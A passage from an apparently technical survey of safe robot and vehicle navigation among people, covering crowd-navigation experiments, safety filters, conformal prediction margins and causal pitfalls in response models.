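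Suppose the robot and a person approach each other head-on and need 0.8 m between them to pass. If both forecasts have the same spread around a straight line, the most probable solution is for each to move 0.4 m aside. If the person's forecast has only half the spread of the robot's, perhaps because their destination is clearer, the person moves 0.16 m and the robot 0.64 m. (This treats the 0.8 m as a fixed requirement and the forecasts as bell curves, so each agent's share is proportional to the square of its spread.)

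Trautman argues that the method also works when a person never gives way. As the robot gets closer, its observations of the person increasingly outweigh its initial assumption that they will cooperate, and it goes around them. He rejects a simpler model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because the robot would then plan as if it controlled the crowd. He considers this behavior obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

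### The cafeteria study

In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues published *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a test of this method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain at lunchtime. It moved at walking pace or slower, with a top speed of 0.3 m/s under the reactive planner. Ceiling cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. The team collected 488 runs over about three months, at densities of up to nearly 1 person per square meter, which they describe as shoulder to shoulder.

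The customers followed no script, but they had to notice the robot. It was originally a low base with a camera and a laptop, nearly invisible to them at densities above 0.3 people per square meter. So the team built it up to about the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

Two of the planners used interacting Gaussian processes. The basic version used one known destination for each person, while the multiple-goal version used several possible destinations, learned from where customers tended to linger. A non-cooperative planner used the same multiple-goal forecasts without the interaction term. Six people also drove the robot by remote control as a baseline.

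An operator stayed within a few meters of the robot. If the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it, and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Assumes people will make room | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative, multiple goals | No | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, one goal | Yes | 89 | 28% |
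| Interacting Gaussian processes, multiple goals | Yes | 108 | 19% |
| Human remote control | Left to the driver | 85 | 0% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multiple-goal cooperative one. It had trouble finding a way through the crowd and moved the robot slowly along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. The basic cooperative planner also did much better than the non-cooperative one, even though its forecasts of where people were going were cruder. This supports the claim that cooperation matters more than the accuracy of individual forecasts.

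The factor of three is partly due to differences in crowd density. About 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs were at densities of roughly 0.55 people per square meter or more, compared with 19% for the multiple-goal planner. If the multiple-goal planner had faced the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative planner and kept its own failure rate at each, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. That is still half the non-cooperative planner's rate, but some of the failure rates behind this estimate come from fewer than ten runs. Above 0.8 people per square meter, all the autonomous planners failed consistently, and human drivers found it extremely hard to get through.

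The team also tested a reactive planner, which worked much like a safety filter. It moved the robot straight toward its goal and forecast people's positions half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. It then discarded every speed with too high a risk of collision and chose the fastest of the rest. This planner had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square meter the robot could not make progress and waited until enough people had left. Since the planner could not steer around anyone, the result doesn't show that every reactive planner would stop at that density.

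At most crowd densities, the multiple-goal planner took about as long as a human driver. The team acknowledges that the operator walking near the robot probably influenced the crowd, but they tried to keep this influence the same for every planner.

### When people do not make room

A planner that assumes people will cooperate may steer a robot toward a gap that never opens. In one cafeteria run, a customer noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path and kept stepping in front of it for fun, and the robot kept turning. This was harmless at the robot's speed, but it shows that people may know that a robot needs a clear path and still block its way.

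Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, measured cooperation more systematically. Eighty participants, two at a time, built block towers at tables around a 3.5 m × 3.5 m space while a robot drove back and forth between the tables. Half took part in Michigan with a slim 25 kg robot, and half in Toulouse with a bulky 227 kg one. The team scored how much each agent contributed to avoiding collisions. A positive score means the agent steered away from a coming collision, and a negative score means it moved toward a more direct one.

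In Michigan, the robot's cooperation score toward the people was 0.03, and the people's score toward the robot was −0.04. In Toulouse, the scores were 0.18 and 0.02. People cooperated less than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan, on average, they did not cooperate. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but the sites also differed in other ways, including the participants' ages.

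The robot used a different forecasting method in each of five trials. Lower forecast error did not make the team of people and robot more productive, which fits Trautman and Krause's argument that accuracy is not the main obstacle. But two forms of their remedy, a planner that assumes cooperation and a neural network that forecasts everyone's paths together, gave no clear advantage over simpler methods. Both led to lower team productivity than a robot that took no account of people.

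A robot that ignores people can be productive because they get out of its way, but they may do so more out of wariness than willingness to share the space. Participants reported more discomfort with this robot than with the one that used the neural network. In Toulouse, discomfort also increased when the robot moved faster and more directly. The study's participants were not asked whether they were afraid of being hit. Still, the interaction term in Trautman and Krause's method makes close encounters improbable without representing whether people keep their distance out of courtesy or fear.

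A safety filter that relies on cooperation makes one more assumption about the other agents, and the robot must still be able to avoid a collision if that assumption is false. A robot that travels at 0.3 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in half a second covers less than 10 cm while braking, so it can approach people and see whether they make room. The car in the earlier examples needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, so by the time it detects that a pedestrian will not step aside, it may be too late to stop. A filter can safely let the car approach only if full braking would still prevent a collision with someone who stays put. This limits how much cooperation can help a fast vehicle, because the vehicle has to leave much of the gap unused until the other person moves.

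### Avoiding the freeze in advance

*Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), tries to keep the robot out of places where it is likely to freeze, without assuming that people will cooperate. A depth camera tracks the people in front of the robot, and the software picks out those who will come closer to the robot. It predicts their positions a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions, like a rubber band stretched around pins. If the robot is about to enter this zone and come too close to someone, the software turns it by the smallest angle that avoids the zone, or steers it behind the nearest person.

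Frozone's largest gains came in a simulated test in which one pedestrian walked straight toward the robot and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started 3 m away, all three comparison methods got stuck or oscillated for more than 10 seconds in every trial, while Frozone, combined with a learned policy, never did. When the pedestrian started 4 m away, the other methods froze in 81% to 100% of trials, and Frozone again never froze.

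These figures come from encounters with one person, so they provide little evidence about freezing in a crowd. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, the combined method reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, and the best competing method did so in 40%. Among five people moving at random, the combined method succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 70% for one competing method. The software switches to the learned policy when crowd density exceeds 1 person per square meter. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

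### Faster joint models and learned policies

Random sampling is a slow way to find cooperative paths, because most combinations drawn from separate forecasts put the robot and people in each other's way. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) replaced random sampling with a direct search that starts from the most likely path for each agent and adjusts all the paths together. They also derived the interaction term from the forecasts themselves, which removes the need to tune parameters such as h and α. Their method took about 0.2 seconds to produce a new plan on a laptop, while drawing 100,000 random samples took 2.3 seconds and gave worse paths.

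Trautman and Patel tested this on recordings of real pedestrians. They removed one person from the recording and had the robot travel between that person's start and end points. In 181 runs of about 10 m each, they counted how often the robot came within 0.21 m of someone, the closest that any two people had passed each other. The new planner did so in 5% of runs, compared with 24% for the dynamic window approach, a widely used reactive method, and 17% for a learned policy called SARL. The new planner's path was more than 25% longer than the removed person's in 1% of runs, compared with 48% for the dynamic window approach.

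The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the test could not show whether they would have cooperated. The test was also easier than moving through a crowd that ignores the robot from the start, because the recorded people had already made room for the person the researchers removed. Trautman and Patel suggest using such tests to rule out bad planners rather than to approve good ones. Simulated people can be even more misleading if they give way too readily. In one simulator, the version with random sampling had no collisions, but on the recordings it came within 0.21 m of someone in 17% of runs.

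A robot can also learn to move through crowds by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in simulation. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) combines a policy learned this way with a method for recovering when the robot loses track of its position. Crowds can hide the walls and corners that a robot uses to locate itself, and a frozen robot cannot move to find them. The recovery method therefore directs the robot toward places with distinctive features, taking into account how easily it can reach them through the crowd.

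But a policy learned in one kind of crowd may fail in another. Trautman and Patel trained SARL in five environments. After training in a dense simulated corridor, its path was more than 25% longer than the human's in 71% of runs and, in the worst case, nearly 24 times as long. After training in a sparse corridor, it came too close to people in 21% of runs.

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) addresses this problem by keeping the policy's inputs similar at every crowd density. The robot always receives data on a fixed number of its nearest neighbors, sorted by distance, and a few summary figures for the whole crowd. During training, it loses points for getting close to people, but the penalty per person shrinks as the area around the robot becomes more crowded. Otherwise, the penalties in a dense crowd could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

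They trained the policy with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an area 3 m square and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 per square meter. At that density, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs and was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a geometric method that assumes each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding the other (*TASC*, 2026), did so in 75% of runs, although it had exact positions and velocities for everyone. SARL did so in 10%. The new policy is a clear improvement, but even in simulation about one run in seven failed at the highest density, and the policy provides no bound on collisions that a filter could use.

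### Moving with the crowd

People in dense crowds often get through by following others who are going their way. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot do the same. A learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow so that it moves along with a suitable group of people. A predictive controller plans the next few steps toward that point while keeping the robot away from people. During training, a separate algorithm groups nearby people by position, speed and direction, and the policy earns a reward when the robot stays close to one of these groups and matches its speed and direction.

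Zhu and colleagues tested the system with recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the robot, and with simulated pedestrians, who started in the same places but used ORCA to avoid it. The predictive controller on its own stood still 5.6% of the time among people who did not react and 1.0% among people who did. The share of runs in which it ran out of time fell from 15% to 2%. ORCA, used as the robot's planner, also froze less often when people reacted. The two learned planners froze more often when people reacted (SARL 5.1% of the time instead of 1.4%), but many of their runs without reactions had ended early in collisions.

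Following the crowd reduced freezing to 0.1% of the time in both conditions. Among people who did not react, it also raised the success rate from 76% to 88%, but the collision rate rose from 9% to 12%. Some runs that had previously ended in a standstill may thus have become collisions, which would be unacceptable for a safety filter.

The system had no collisions and no freezing in 20 trials at a science museum, often with around ten people nearby. For safety, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors saw a person walking with it and may have given it more room. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) describes a similar method in which the robot follows one person at a time. A robot using it travelled through a crowded 150 m campus corridor without a collision, switching to someone else when the person in front slowed down.

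A robot can follow someone through a crowd only if that person is going its way. It can also plan a route that avoids the crowd. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, forecast where people will gather in a building and choose the robot's route between its stops accordingly, updating it as new people come into view.

Researchers still disagree about how simulated people should behave. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a benchmark in which 20 people avoid one another but do not react to the robot, so a policy can't learn to push through recklessly and rely on them to move. If Trautman and Krause are right, this also removes the cooperation that makes a dense crowd passable, although at the benchmark's density of 0.14 people per square meter, the robot usually has enough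 room without it.

A robot can freeze even when only a few people are nearby. *CoopUQ* (2026) reports tests with real robots in four indoor settings, each with one to three pedestrians who had not been told to avoid the robots. Robots ran out of time mainly because they slowed down or moved back and forth to stay safe among furniture and people who kept walking close by.

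## Forecasts with a measured margin of error

A driver halfway through a left turn could still swing right, but hardly anyone does. A filter that uses a purely physical control bound has to keep space clear for such possibilities. Learned forecasts can reduce the space it needs, provided the filter still protects people when the forecasts are wrong. One approach uses the forecast to select a narrower control bound. Another keeps the forecast path and surrounds it with a margin that engineers measure from the forecaster's past errors.

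### A control bound for each maneuver

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, divided driving into six modes: slowing down, holding speed, speeding up, turning left, turning right and circling a roundabout. They extracted about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from forecasts for a T-intersection and a roundabout, grouped the pairs by mode, and drew a rectangle around each group. Using each rectangle as a control bound, they solved the game between the two cars in advance and stored the result as a table. They computed a seventh table for the worst that the other car can physically do.

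On the road, a learned forecaster predicts the other car's path, and the software assigns that path to a mode. The filter then uses the table for that mode, or the worst-case table if the path fits no mode.

Li and colleagues simulated six encounters, each with 10 or 20 starting positions. The cars came within 1 m of each other 55 times without a filter, 2 times with the worst-case filter and 4 times with the forecast-based filter. In five of the six encounters, the forecast-based filter pushed the car off its planned path by 15% to 37% less, on average, than the worst-case filter. In the sixth, the average deviation was 69% larger. The forecast-based filter had steered the car away from oncoming traffic and up to a curb, and a separate filter for curbs then kept it moving in the same direction.

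These gains over the worst case were measured under ideal conditions, because the other car always drove exactly as forecast. Li and colleagues calculate the probability that the guarantee holds by multiplying the forecaster's probability for the path by the classifier's probability for the mode. If both are 90%, the result is 81%. But both are the software's own estimates, so the 81% means little unless drivers behave as forecast that often.

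### Widening the bound after a surprise

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) narrow the bound without fixed modes. They keep every action whose probability, given the robot's current belief, is above a threshold, and treat all of these actions as equally possible. In their simulated example, the robot's model contained two goals that a person might be walking toward, but the person walked straight between them. A conventional probabilistic forecast gave the straight path too little probability, and the robot collided with the person. With the threshold, the forecast still included walking straight ahead, and the robot went around the person. The resulting region was also much smaller than the worst-case one, though setting the threshold too high would make it too small.

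This method tolerates a somewhat wrong model, but it doesn't measure how wrong the model is. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, added such a measure. Their model gives each action u that a person might take in state x the probability

> P(u | x) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, u))

where Q is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal, such as reaching a door by the shortest route. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Researchers often interpret β as a person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues use it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and only looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill.

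The robot updates its belief about β after every step the person takes. Suppose it considers only a high and a low value, each with an initial probability of 50%. A sidestep has a probability of 1% under high confidence and 20% under low confidence. After one sidestep, the probability of high confidence falls to about 5%, and the forecast spreads out in all directions. If a step toward the goal has a probability of 90% under high confidence and 25% under low confidence, three such steps then raise the probability of high confidence to 70%.

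Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive forecast with two forecasts with fixed confidence, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the robot's model, the quadcopter with the adaptive forecast kept a greater distance from them and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, the quadcopter with the adaptive forecast kept a similar distance and arrived several seconds sooner. The comparison did not include a worst-case bound. The planner also estimated the risk of a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment, which is optimistic because a path with a 1% risk at each of ten moments could have a total risk of up to 10%.

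Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts a driver's actions as bell curves. When a driver does something to which the network assigned a low probability, their method widens the curves by a factor of up to nearly six. The filter then needs the region the other car could reach under the wider bound. Computing this region from scratch would take too long, so they trained a second neural network in advance to supply it for any bound in about 4 milliseconds.

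They tested this on two traffic scenes that are rare in the network's training data. In one, a car made a U-turn from the far right lane while the ego car approached at 21 m/s. With the wider bound, the ego car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped comfortably. With the original forecast, it detected the danger only 10 m before the line and crashed, because it needed 22 m to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the ego car detected the danger at 48 m with the wider bound and at 6 m with the original forecast.

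Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence level by hand to work in both scenes, so their results do not show how often the method would help in ordinary traffic. They also did not compare it with the worst case. Tian, Sun and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a related method in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021). They found that method less conservative than traditional safety methods on recorded traffic.

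The confidence level adjusts the bound in the right direction, but an engineer cannot use it to determine how often a driver will exceed the bound. Nakamura and Bansal's bound covers only the middle 7.5% of each bell curve, a figure they chose to match the size of regions from earlier work.

### Counting past errors

Split conformal prediction sets the margin by counting how often the forecaster has been wrong, and by how much. It has five steps:

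1. Record how people move and set some of the recordings aside as a calibration set. Train the forecaster only on the rest.
2. Run the forecaster on each calibration recording and measure the distance between the forecast position and the person's actual position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. For K errors and an allowed error rate δ, compute p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), round it up, and take the p-th smallest error.
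5. In operation, draw a circle with this radius around each forecast position. This is the prediction set.

With 99 calibration trajectories and an allowed error rate of 10%, p is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 m, the circle has a radius of 0.6 m.

This works because of how the new person's error ranks among all 100 errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes this person from the people in the recordings, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies outside the circle only if it ranks 91st or higher, and the probability of that is 10 in 100. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the forecaster is poor, though a poor forecaster's circle will be larger.

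### Covering a whole path

The calculation above covers one moment, but a planner that looks 20 steps ahead needs all 20 circles to contain the person. If each circle can fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails may be far higher. The simplest remedy is to divide the 10% equally among the steps, so that each circle can fail only 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one circle fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within 10%.

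This takes more data. With 99 trajectories, p is 100 × 0.995 = 99.5, which rounds up to 100. There are only 99 errors, so the method returns an infinite radius. It needs at least 199 trajectories. With exactly 199, the radius is the largest error, so one unusual walk determines the margin used for everyone.

| Steps to cover | Allowed error for the whole path | Allowed error per step | Fewest calibration trajectories |
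|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.083% | 1,199 |
| 80 | 1% | 0.0125% | 7,999 |

The equal split is also wasteful, because errors at neighboring steps usually occur together. Someone who is 1 m from their forecast position now will still be about 1 m off a tenth of a second later, but the sum counts these as separate failures. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead score each calibration trajectory by its largest error at any step. Each trajectory then has a single score, and the 90th smallest of 99 such scores covers the whole path.

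The drawback is that the radius is the same at every step, although forecasts are much better for the near future. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a constant for its step before taking the largest, so the circles can start small and grow.

### The pedestrian beside the road

In the pedestrian example, the person waits 1 m to the side of the car's path, and the car needs 1.5 seconds to clear the crossing point. If the forecast is that the person will stay where they are, engineers could calibrate it by recording 99 people standing beside a road and measuring the farthest each one moves from their starting place within 1.5 seconds. The car may pass if the radius calculated from these distances is below 1 m.

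If the 90th smallest distance is 0.6 m, the circle ends 0.4 m short of the path, and the car keeps its speed. If it is 1.4 m, the car has to brake. The control bound of 2 m/s gave a radius of 3 m.

Few people would accept a 10% error rate for a car. With the same 99 recordings and an allowed error of 1%, p is 99, so the radius is the largest distance in the set. If even one of the 99 people stepped into the car's path, the car would brake for everyone who stands there.

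### Conformal planners and filters

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, turned the circles into constraints for a planner that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead:

> ‖x_k − ŷ_k‖ ≥ r_k + s at every step k of the plan

Here x_k is the ego agent's planned position, ŷ_k is the other agent's forecast position, r_k is the conformal radius and s is the required safety distance. If the other agent is within r_k of the forecast position, the ego agent is at least s away from it. The proof holds only if the planner finds a permitted plan in every cycle, so it does not cover a robot that freezes because the circles leave no way through.

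In their first test, Lindemann and colleagues had a robot move among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They trained a neural network on 2,000 recordings, calibrated it on another 2,000 and allowed a total error of 5%. The pedestrians stayed inside all their circles in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6% instead of the required 95%, which illustrates how much unnecessary margin the equal split adds. Replanning at every step lowered the average value of the function the planner minimizes by 11% compared with planning once at the start, because the circles for the next step are smaller than those for later steps.

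In the second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, planning twice a second for 30 seconds. It violated its safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. But the guarantee was weaker than the intended 95%. With only 1,500 calibration trajectories, Lindemann and colleagues divided the permitted 5% error over 30 steps instead of the drive's 60, so the permitted errors add up to 10% over the whole drive. They also let the planner violate the distance constraint with a penalty, since it might otherwise have found no plan.

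*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses the same circles in a safety filter. Its task policy is a controller trained by trial and error to reach a goal among other moving agents. The filter simulates where the task policy would take the robot over the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds, and outputs actions that keep the robot close to that path but outside the circles. The filter is a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated trajectories.

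Strawn and colleagues made 1,000 simulated runs for each number of other agents. These are the results with four:

| Task policy | Filter | Collisions | Timeouts | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | No | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned controller | Yes | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | No | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA | Yes | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter removed about 80% of the learned controller's collisions and made its trips 10% longer. With ORCA, which was already cautious, the filter mainly reduced timeouts. The team also trained a filter that assumed that prediction errors follow a bell curve. Its regions contained the other agents 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the conformal circles, but the robot took 10.1 seconds to reach its goal.

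The experiment is good evidence that the filter helps, but it does not establish a 99% guarantee. The stated settings were a 1% error over 80 steps and 1,000 calibration trajectories, but the formula above requires at least 7,999 trajectories for a finite radius at that error and number of steps. The filter learned to avoid the circles through penalties during training, and nothing forces it to obey the constraint in operation. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a filter that has learned its task perfectly.

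Researchers have continued to use this design with many kinds of forecaster, because the calibration does not depend on how the forecast works. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball. The planner fits a constant velocity to each obstacle's recent positions and enlarges the obstacle at each future step by a conformal radius.

### An average over situations

Coverage of 90% is an average over people, so it can be much lower for some of them. Suppose that 91 of the 99 people recorded beside the road stayed where they were and 8 stepped into it. The 90th smallest error is then close to zero, so the predicted circles are tiny and the car drives past everyone who stands 1 m from its path. About 92% of people stay inside their circles, which is more than the required 90%. But coverage is zero for the people who step into the road, the only people who needed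 the filter.

Engineers could calibrate separately for people who look toward the road or who have just started to move. Each group would need its own recordings, and the result would still be an average within the group.

The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. Any particular set of 99 trajectories could have unusually small prediction errors and give a radius that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter rule that makes this unlikely. To be 95% sure that the coverage is at least 90%, an engineer must subtract √(ln 20 / 2K) from the allowed error of 10%, where K is the number of calibration trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, this leaves 6.1%. With 99, the correction is 12.3%, which is more than the allowed error, so the rule cannot give this assurance.

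The ranking argument works only if the new person could just as well have been one of the people in the recordings. It fails if the robot's behavior changes how people move, and Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot has no such effect. It also fails when conditions change for other reasons. For example, recordings from a quiet morning may not show how people move during the evening rush.

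### When conditions change

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the radius during operation. After each forecast, the software checks whether the person was inside the circle and changes the allowed error accordingly:

> δ_next = δ_now + γ · (δ_target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. If the target is 10% and γ is 0.05, a miss lowers the allowed error by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5 points. With 99 calibration errors, one miss moves the radius from the 90th smallest error to the 95th, and a second miss in a row moves it to the 99th. After a third straight miss, the allowed error is below zero and the circle becomes infinite. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so in the long run about 10% of the forecasts miss, no matter how the traffic changes.

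*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds a safety filter from such regions while the robot is moving. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines adaptive intervals with a control barrier function.

Rahaman and colleagues point out that adaptive methods guarantee only an average miss rate over time. The misses can all come in the first minutes after traffic becomes denser. The correction also comes late, because the software can't check a forecast for 1.5 seconds ahead until 1.5 seconds have passed. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the first miss may cause a collision before the software can correct for it.

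Robust conformal prediction enlarges the circles in advance. The engineer chooses a number r that limits how far the new errors may differ from the calibration errors, and the method adds a margin that covers every change within that limit. In the version that Rahaman and colleagues tested, r is the most that any error may grow, so the margin equals r. If the calibrated radius is 0.6 m and errors may grow by up to 0.3 m, the new radius is 0.9 m, and the car can still pass the pedestrian. If errors may grow by up to 0.5 m, the car has to brake. Covering every kind of traffic with one fixed calibration set therefore requires a large r, which makes the filter very conservative.

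Rahaman and colleagues reduce r by generating calibration data for current conditions. They assume that the robot can observe a quantity that reflects changes in conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, to produce typical forecast errors for any value of this quantity. In operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates several hundred artificial errors, calculates the radius from them and adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real errors.

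The test used a simulated two-lane corridor in which a robot had to avoid two other agents. Across ten environments, the other agents' goals lay progressively farther to the side, and the agents moved slightly faster than in the original data. The robot identified each environment from their average sideways speed. The diffusion model was trained on five of the ten environments. The target was 90% coverage.

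A robot that planned only at the start often violated its safety distance when it used circles from the original data. Artificial data without the extra margin also led to violations. With the margin, coverage reached the target in all ten environments, and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the circles were too small, so part of the protection came from the planner's ability to react.

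Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors kept each planning cycle under half a second, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the planner alone. A car at 10 m/s travels up to 5 m in that half second. Estimating r is a larger difficulty. Rahaman and colleagues use data recorded under the new conditions or, if they have none, under the most similar conditions available. They acknowledge that nobody can know how large the change is without prior knowledge. Their tests changed speeds and goals but not the number of agents, so it is still unknown how well the method works in denser traffic.

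## Forecasts that depend on the robot's own plan

A driver who wants to merge into a full lane edges toward a gap and watches whether the car behind the gap slows down. A forecast that predicts the same future for the other car whatever the ego agent does is little help here, because if it predicts that the other car won't make room, the ego agent never tries to merge. With a response model, a planner or filter can compare what the other driver would do if the ego agent edged forward and if it waited.

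### Three kinds of response model

A conditional prediction model learns responses from recorded traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021), published by the driverless-car company Waymo, describes a model that takes a possible future trajectory of the ego car as an input and returns probabilities for the trajectories of the other road users. A planner can enter several trajectories and compare the results. The model needs no theory of what drivers want, but using it this way assumes that people will respond to the ego car as they responded to recorded cars that drove the same trajectory.

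Engineers can also specify by hand how other agents respond to the robot. For merging, *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) first predicts what the other driver would do if the ego car were absent, then attributes any change in that behavior to the ego car.

A leader and follower game, also known as a Stackelberg game, derives the response from the other agent's goals. The ego agent commits to a plan u, and the other agent picks the reply d*(u) that suits it best:

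> choose the u that minimizes C_ego(u, d*(u)), where d*(u) is the d that minimizes C_other(u, d)

The game assumes that the other driver knows the ego agent's plan and adapts to it. Its inputs are the two agents' cost functions, which might combine lost time with the harm from a collision, and its output is one response from the other driver for each ego plan. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) mentions an earlier planner of this kind, and work on that planner showed that a computer can learn the human's cost function.

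In a simultaneous game, neither agent knows the other's plan when it chooses its own. The inputs are again the two cost functions, but the output is an equilibrium, which is a pair of plans that neither agent could improve on by changing only its own. This model assumes that the other driver takes the ego agent's goals into account and that both settle on the same equilibrium. (Interacting Gaussian processes also forecast everyone together, but with probabilities instead of costs.)

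Suppose two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Yielding delays either driver by 4 seconds, and both consider a collision as bad as a 400-second delay. In the leader and follower game, the ego car should go, because the other driver will then yield rather than collide. In the simultaneous game, that outcome is an equilibrium, but so is the one in which the ego car yields and the other driver goes. The drivers' preferences are the same in both games, so the confidence that the other driver will yield comes entirely from the assumption that the ego car moves first and the other driver knows it.

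### Seeing a car go first and sending it first

A model that learns from recordings can make a subtler mistake. Suppose engineers record 1,000 encounters at a narrow crossing. In half of them, the other driver is already slowing down, and in the other half they keep their speed. The recorded drivers mostly go first when they see the other car slowing. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Other driver on approach | Encounters | Recorded driver went first | Other driver then yielded |
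|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 500 | 400 | 396 (99%) |
| Keeping speed | 500 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 404 (96%) |

When a recorded driver went first, the other driver yielded 96% of the time. Suppose a filter lets the car go first whenever the probability of yielding is at least 95%, but doesn't take into account whether the other driver is slowing. It will then let the car go first in every encounter, including the half in which the other driver is keeping their speed. Of 1,000 drivers, 495 of the 500 who are slowing and 200 of the 500 who are keeping their speed will yield, a total of 695, or about 70%. The remaining 305 will not yield, compared with the 38 the filter predicted.

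The two percentages answer different questions:

> P(yield | go) = sum over z of P(yield | go, z) · P(z | go)
>
> P(yield | do(go)) = sum over z of P(yield | go, z) · P(z)

Here z is whether the other driver is already slowing. The upper line, a conditional prediction, describes encounters in which a driver was observed going first. The lower line, an interventional prediction, describes what happens when a planner sends the car first regardless of z. The "do" marks an action imposed from outside. Both lines use the same responses but weight them differently. The other driver was already slowing in 95% of the encounters in which the recorded driver went first, but in only 50% of all encounters.

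*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyzes the same error in neural networks that generate sequences of actions, and calls it a delusion. The network treats its own action as evidence about the situation, although the action adds no information beyond the network's input. The paper also shows that the error disappears if z is observed, because the conditional and interventional predictions then agree. A filter that measures whether the other car is slowing would use 99% if it is and 40% if it isn't, and would send its own car first only if the other is slowing. But human drivers may also respond to a wave or a glance, which a recording of positions and speeds leaves out.

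### A leak from the future

Even a complete record of the starting situation does not remove the problem if the model receives the ego car's whole future trajectory. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) points out that the later part of a recorded trajectory contains the driver's reactions to the other car. If the recorded driver accelerated in the third second, the other driver had probably braked a second earlier. A model can therefore use the later acceleration to predict the earlier braking, but on the road the other driver sees only what the ego car has done so far.

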